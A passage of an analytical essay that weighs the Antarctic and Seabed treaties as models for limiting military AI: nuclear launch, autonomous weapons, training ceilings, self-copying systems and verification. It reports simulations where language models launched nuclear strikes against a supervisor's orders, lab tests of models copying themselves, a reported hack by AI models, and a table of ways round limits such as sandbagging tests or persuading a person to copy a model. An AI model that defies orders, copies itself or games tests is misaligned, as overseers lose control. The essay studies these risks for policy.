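The best argument for the analogy is that a ban can be easier early on, when, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon and no part of the bureaucracy has a stake in defending it. The seabed negotiations fit this pattern. The United States gave up missiles it had never deployed there but kept the microphones it had, partly because the microphones were more useful, but also because by 1969 they had crews, budgets and admirals who relied on them. On this argument, governments should ban a dangerous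 use of AI before any armed force has a unit that operates it.

The Seabed Treaty is also evidence against the claim that AI is already too widespread for a freeze. Navies already had many nuclear weapons at sea in 1971, and the treaty banned only one further way of deploying them, which was placing them on the seabed.

The most serious reply is that governments today know much less about what they would be giving up than governments did in 1959 and 1971. An officer then could work out that a missile capsule on the ocean floor would be harder to communicate with than a submarine. Nobody can predict as confidently how valuable a given use of AI will be in ten years, and a government that is unsure may prefer not to give it up.

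Uncertainty can also lead governments to word a ban badly. In 1899 they banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the text did not cover. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they are based on what a weapon is meant to do rather than on technical details. That favours the Antarctic wording, which covers any military measure, over a seabed-style list of forbidden objects. But the Antarctic wording leaves inspectors to guess at intentions, which is even harder with software.

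### Nowhere to keep it out of

The main argument against the analogy is that AI, unlike Antarctica or the seabed, is not a place. A domain freeze applies only within a boundary. Governments could accept a strict rule for Antarctica because it did not affect their armies at home. But the same AI model may help a hospital read scans and an air force sort photographs, so a ban would have to restrict civilian uses or leave the technology available to the armed forces.

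This objection is right about AI as a whole. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and reach the same conclusion about banning all military uses of it. But they add that governments did try to control particular products of industry, such as submarines, aircraft and poison gas. Where those efforts failed, the cause was usually how the weapons worked in battle, and seldom the difficulty of defining a submarine or an aeroplane. For example, a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the rules required, was an easy target.

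The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is the best reply to the objection. Surgeons, builders and printers use lasers every day, yet governments banned one use before any army had adopted it widely. The rule forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but does not limit how powerful a laser may be. It has no geographical boundary, and it has held so far. The two treaties and the laser ban all prohibit specific acts that governments could name, and the Antarctic Treaty happened to define its acts by location.

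But the laser ban, like the Seabed Treaty, relies on the words "specifically designed", which fit a frontier model badly because its developers do not design it specifically for any task. A model that writes business letters could also give orders to a drone if somebody connected the two. An AI rule that copied this wording could cover the equipment around the model, such as a link to a weapon's controls, but would rarely cover the model itself. The laser ban was also easy for armed forces to accept because they could keep weapons that dazzle an enemy temporarily. States would probably want a similar substitute before giving up a use of AI.

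Writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir suggests another answer, which is to choose limits that help each country even if its rivals ignore them. His main example is requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. He argues that an army whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself first. Such limits would remove much of the need for trust, but Amir underestimates the pressure to act quickly. A commander who expects the enemy's drones to react in a second may decide that waiting for a human is the greater danger.

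### What researchers make of the comparison

Hatz systematically reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Few recommend copying a nuclear institution as it stands. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and most of these also describe the obstacles at length: software is harder to track than uranium, companies lead the research, and governments disagree about the risks. Several conclude that states should control advanced chips because they cannot easily monitor software. Baker, in one of the 43, argues more hopefully that states could make checking AI about as manageable as checking nuclear arms if they concentrated on chips and prepared the methods early.

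Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not alike, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers lessons from plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz's review supports this modest claim, but it does not show that a treaty on the nuclear model would work for AI. The review includes only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it probably under-represents researchers who saw no point in the comparison.

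The review does not mention Antarctica or the seabed. Her search terms included "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but, as far as she lists them, no treaty about a place, so she could have missed a study devoted to Antarctica. At least one of the 43, the 2022 report by Scharre and Lamberth, discusses both treaties, but only briefly, among dozens of other agreements, and it does not test AI against either one. In their 2023 article, Lamberth and Scharre list both places among the successful early bans but draw their main lessons from the period from 1868 to 1938, when the leading powers met more than 15 times to discuss industrial weapons, with modest results.

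Other writers also draw on precedents besides the Antarctic and seabed treaties. McNamara recommends as models the Cold War practice of reciprocal restraint and the stigma that developed around nuclear weapons. A Hoover Institution paper draws parallels with the nuclear arms and narcotics races of the period when the Antarctic Treaty was signed, and argues for a new détente built on AI arms control. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The speaker adds that these precedents do not make a treaty on superintelligence routine.

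The most direct comparison comes from the forum post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, which likens many proposals for AI treaties to the Antarctic Treaty, meaning that they deal with something other than the main danger. The post describes the treaty as a ban on nuclear tests and waste disposal, leaving out its ban on all military measures and its right of inspection. The post's main point is still fair, since the Antarctic Treaty did not remove any warheads from any country's arsenal.

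An agreement on a side issue may lead to further agreements. Musto reports that diplomats and journalists credited the Antarctic Treaty with helping to "create the foundations of confidence" for the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Scharre and Lamberth also find that new agreements often build on earlier ones. The effect is hard to measure, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both superpowers a much stronger reason to sign the test ban.

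## AI limits that could borrow from the two treaties

An early ban on AI has to cover a use that no government has adopted and that negotiators can describe in a sentence or two. Researchers and diplomats have proposed limits on AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, on autonomous weapons in certain places or against people, on training runs above a set size, and on systems that copy themselves without permission. No government yet appears to use AI in nuclear launch decisions or to use self-copying systems. But armed forces already use autonomous weapons, and AI companies passed the strictest proposed limit on training years ago.

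### The decision to launch

There is no public evidence that any government has let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership was lost, Perimeter would have passed the power to launch to a few officers in a bunker. By most accounts, those officers still had to decide whether to launch.

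*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, reports that President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was political and included no way to verify it. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither statement. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, but the law does not specify whether officers or a machine would carry it out.

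The United States and China gave up little by making this promise. Both have submarines that could strike back after a surprise attack, so neither needs a machine that launches within seconds. A smaller nuclear power that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of a war has more reason to automate its launches.

AI is nevertheless getting closer to the decision to launch. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a Pentagon plan to pool data from all the armed services and have AI sort it for commanders. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system. If an officer orders a launch because a program reports incoming missiles, a human has made the decision but relied on the program's judgement.

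Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These simulations are weak evidence of how a real command system would behave, but they are a good reason to keep such models away from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

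### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, dates from the 1990s, so a freeze on the whole category would be about 30 years late.

The International Committee of the Red Cross made a narrower proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and restrict the rest, for instance to places without civilians. The ban on targeting people may also be too late. UN experts reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had faced Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though it is uncertain whether the drones attacked anyone on their own. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have a strong motive to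 build drones that can finish an attack alone.

A ban limited to certain places would be closest to the two treaties. The Antarctic Treaty already keeps autonomous weapons out of Antarctica because it prohibits military measures there. A similar ban might be useful in the waters where missile submarines patrol, since a country that feared for its submarines might be quicker to use its missiles. But the US Navy has tested Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship designed to follow submarines, and would probably defend its freedom to use such ships as firmly as it defended its seabed microphones in 1969.

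Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the convention that also bans blinding lasers. Decisions there need consensus, and *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the states most active in developing these weapons are blocking a binding rule. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that governments must ban autonomous weapons, according to the Russian state media outlet Sputnik (*Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major*, 2026). The US Defense Department, by contrast, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability had not passed.

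Wan and colleagues suggest leaving the Geneva talks and copying the campaign against cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of frustrated governments set a goal and a two-year deadline, allowed votes and invited campaigners to take part. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less acceptable over time. But it would lack the participation of both superpowers, which gave the Antarctic and seabed treaties most of their importance.

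### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day, using "SI", for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from the same interview:

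- Humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for major military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These rules differ in scope. The broadest would cover a single drone strike. The narrowest would only require a human to make the decision to start a war, so a general could leave every later decision to machines.

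The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

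Human involvement can also be a weak safeguard. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, most of them children. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation that blamed an American AI targeting system using old data that still listed the school as a military site. The people involved in the decision deferred to the system, so the attack would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions.

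Russia could join a pledge on nuclear launch through another channel, the dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised when they met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it.

### Training runs

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many. The limit would therefore ban something companies already do, much as a ban on missile submarines in 1971 would have banned something navies already did.

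A ceiling on the size of AI training runs, set above every run so far, would be a true freeze, because nobody would have to give up an existing model. But companies have spent heavily on data centres expecting larger runs, so it would start to cost them money within a year or two. The European Union avoids this conflict by using size only as a trigger for regulation. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties.

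Neither the American nor the Chinese government has backed a ceiling. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit Trump was open to "reasonable" rules but not to any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. That promise covers only OpenAI, and the company can withdraw it.

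### Systems that copy themselves

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This limit resembles the seabed ban in that no government has an obvious use for a system that escapes its control.

In laboratory tests, AI models have already come close to breaking a limit on self-copying. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two freely available models, when told to, had made working copies of themselves on the computer they were running on. One succeeded in half its trials and the other in nine out of ten. Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that the best models could perform many of the steps needed to spread to other computers, such as renting them, but failed at others, such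 as passing identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an AI system that copied itself to outside computers without permission and kept running there. But Roytburg reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. A system that can break into a company's computers has several of the skills it would need to copy itself onto them.

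Armed forces and spy agencies might still resist a broad rule, because self-copying programs make effective cyberweapons. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. A government might want an AI version that spreads on its orders.

### The dialogue that began in September

The United States and China held their first official talks under the new AI dialogue in New York in September 2026. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, chaired the talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the AI talks took place within the trade consultations.

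The US and Chinese governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September in nearly identical statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither statement bans anything. The Chinese statement calls the technology AI, while the American one calls it super intelligence.

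In early November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported they had set 27 November for the second round. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

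Because trade officials run the dialogue, the two governments may bargain over AI safety and chip sales together. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The trade truce between the two countries was due to expire on 10 January 2027. By contrast, an arms control agency with no responsibility for tariffs had pressed for the American seabed draft in 1969.

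China also wants a wider forum. Its foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Two months earlier, China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Trump has told the UN that the United States rejects international control of AI.

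Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different sequence to the Security Council. Roytburg reports that he wanted governments to start with small bans that every country could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check one another, and finally build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alert system, which requires less of them than a ban or an inspection.

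### Inspectors in a data centre

Antarctic inspectors may enter any station at any time, and a treaty on AI could give inspectors the same right in data centres. Other treaties have allowed inspections at more secretive sites. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point to the treaty on chemical weapons, under which a member may not refuse an inspection that another member requests at 12 hours' notice. Under the 1991 START I treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could stay round the clock outside certain missile plants and check every vehicle large enough to hold an item the treaty covered. Inspectors could count crates of chips at the gate of a data centre in the same way.

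Counting chips would help to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. But neither chip counts nor satellite photographs would reveal what a model was learning to do, because the chips perform the same kind of arithmetic for every model. A developer can also train a general model under inspection and later adapt it for military use elsewhere, with far fewer chips.

Fujimoto and Benz show that no instrument gives an accepted reading of a trained model. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had such an instrument for telling the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. It measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, and both governments accepted the readings. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but experts do not yet agree on what counts as proof.

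The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial answer in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors could then rerun a short stretch of the training, and if the result matched the snapshots, they would know that the declared run was the real one. They would still have to judge whether the data was harmless, and the developer would have to trust them with some of its most valuable secrets.

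Secrecy is likely to be the main obstacle to inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a plan for checking compliance with the biological weapons ban because it feared the plan would expose proprietary information. A data centre may hold a company's best model, its customers' records and, on neighbouring machines, a defence ministry's files, and anyone who steals a model can use it. The Soviet Union had nothing as valuable at risk when it opened its Antarctic station Molodezhnaya to Americans.

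Visits to data centres would help little with the other limits. A program that could launch missiles would run in a military command post, which no nuclear power would open to a rival. Visits to arms factories would not help much with autonomous weapons either, since the weapons' owners can replace the software afterwards.

### What satellites and power meters can find

The Seabed Treaty's right to watch from outside transfers better to AI, because satellites can photograph large data centres and their substations, cooling equipment and, often, dedicated power plants. Outside analysts already estimate the capacity of the biggest sites from satellite images and building permits.

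How well this works depends on where governments set the limit. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies used in 2023 and 2024, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The table applies these figures to two possible limits.

| Ceiling on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in about a month | Power needed | Visible from space? |
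|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations | 100,000 | 140 megawatts, enough for a small city | Yes |
| 10²⁴ calculations | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts, enough for over a thousand American homes | Hardly: an ordinary warehouse would do |

A high ceiling is fairly easy to police from outside but restricts only the largest companies. The low ceiling that Scher and colleagues want would also need inspectors and a reliable record of who owns which chips. Newer chips make the problem worse because they do more calculations with the same power.

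Even at a large site, observers could not easily tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. Electricity use gives some clues, since training draws power continuously while demand from chatbot users tends to rise and fall with the time of day. An operator could disguise the pattern by mixing the two kinds of work.

### A duty to answer questions

Under rules borrowed from the Seabed Treaty, if American satellites found a large new data centre in western China that appeared in no public plan, the United States would ask what it was for and China would have to consult. The United States could then tell other parties and propose an inspection.

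Bessent described the U.S.-China channel announced in September as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about its own serious AI incidents. The channel gives neither side a right to ask about a suspicious site or a duty to reply. Officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

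Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, lists such a line among the limits that would benefit each country whatever its rival did, since neither wants to stumble into a war. But a government whose AI system had escaped would have to admit this to its main competitor, perhaps before it knew how the system had got out. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. An AI system that spread quietly might leave a less obvious trace, so a government could hope to keep the escape secret.

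A duty to consult would also need a deadline. The Seabed Treaty has none, which matters less for a seabed structure that will still be there next year. A training run may last only a month or two, and consultations could easily take that long. After that, the developer can copy and hide the trained model. Advance notice, as the Antarctic Treaty requires, would suit training runs better, although governments in Antarctica have been careless about giving it.

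Insiders may reveal more than any of these procedures. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Wasil and colleagues studied both cases. Thousands of civilians work for the companies that train frontier models, and some of them would notice an undeclared training run. A treaty could protect those who reported one, though the protection would be much less effective in China than in the United States.

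### The national security exemption

States have already demanded exemptions from AI rules that resemble the seabed treaty's 12-mile coastal zone. The European Union's AI law does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt their national security work.

An AI exemption for national security would do more damage than the Seabed Treaty's exemption for the 12-mile coastal zone, which has a fixed boundary and which few states wanted to use. National security has no clear boundary, and it covers the work that rivals would most like to limit. A government could also exempt a civilian model by signing a contract with the company that made it.

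A treaty could instead confine the exemption to a few declared sites with a fixed total of electrical power, which other parties could roughly check by satellite. Military runs beyond that total would count like any others. The limit on nuclear launch should have no exemption, because it applies only to armed forces and exempting them would leave no one bound by it.

### Wording that new techniques can get round

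The ban on "emplacing" weapons suited the anchored mines and capsules of 1969 but is a poor fit for a drone that parks itself on the seabed. AI limits that name a particular technique would become outdated faster, because developers change their methods every few months.

| Limit | Wording tied to one technique | A way round it | Wording tied to the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No AI may launch a nuclear weapon | Use a simple automatic trigger and say that it is not AI | No launch without an order from a named human official |
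| Attacks on people | No fully autonomous weapon may target people | Have an officer approve hundreds of targets with one click | A person must check and approve each target |
| Training | No run above a set number of calculations | Train several smaller models that work together, or learn from a larger model's answers | No model with certain dangerous abilities, however trained |
| Self-copying | No system may copy its own files | Train a near-equivalent, or persuade a person to do the copying | No system may start another without approval from the owner of the computers |

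The effect of a limit on self-copying depends on whose approval counts. A self-copying cyberweapon has its maker's permission but not its victim's, so a rule that required only the developer's consent would permit it. The Beijing scientists addressed another gap by counting the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability as copying.

Wording based on the act is harder to enforce for training than for the other limits. A limit on calculations can at least be set as a specific number, but to ban dangerous abilities, governments would have to agree on tests, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could lead to shared tests, if both sides are willing to reveal how they look for weaknesses.

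Nuclear launch is easy to define, and a rule about who gives the order would cover a chatbot, a Soviet-style relay or a system not yet invented. The rule would not settle how much an official may rely on a machine's advice. The two governments could record an agreed interpretation on that point at a later round of their dialogue, for example that the official must see warning data that no AI system has filtered.
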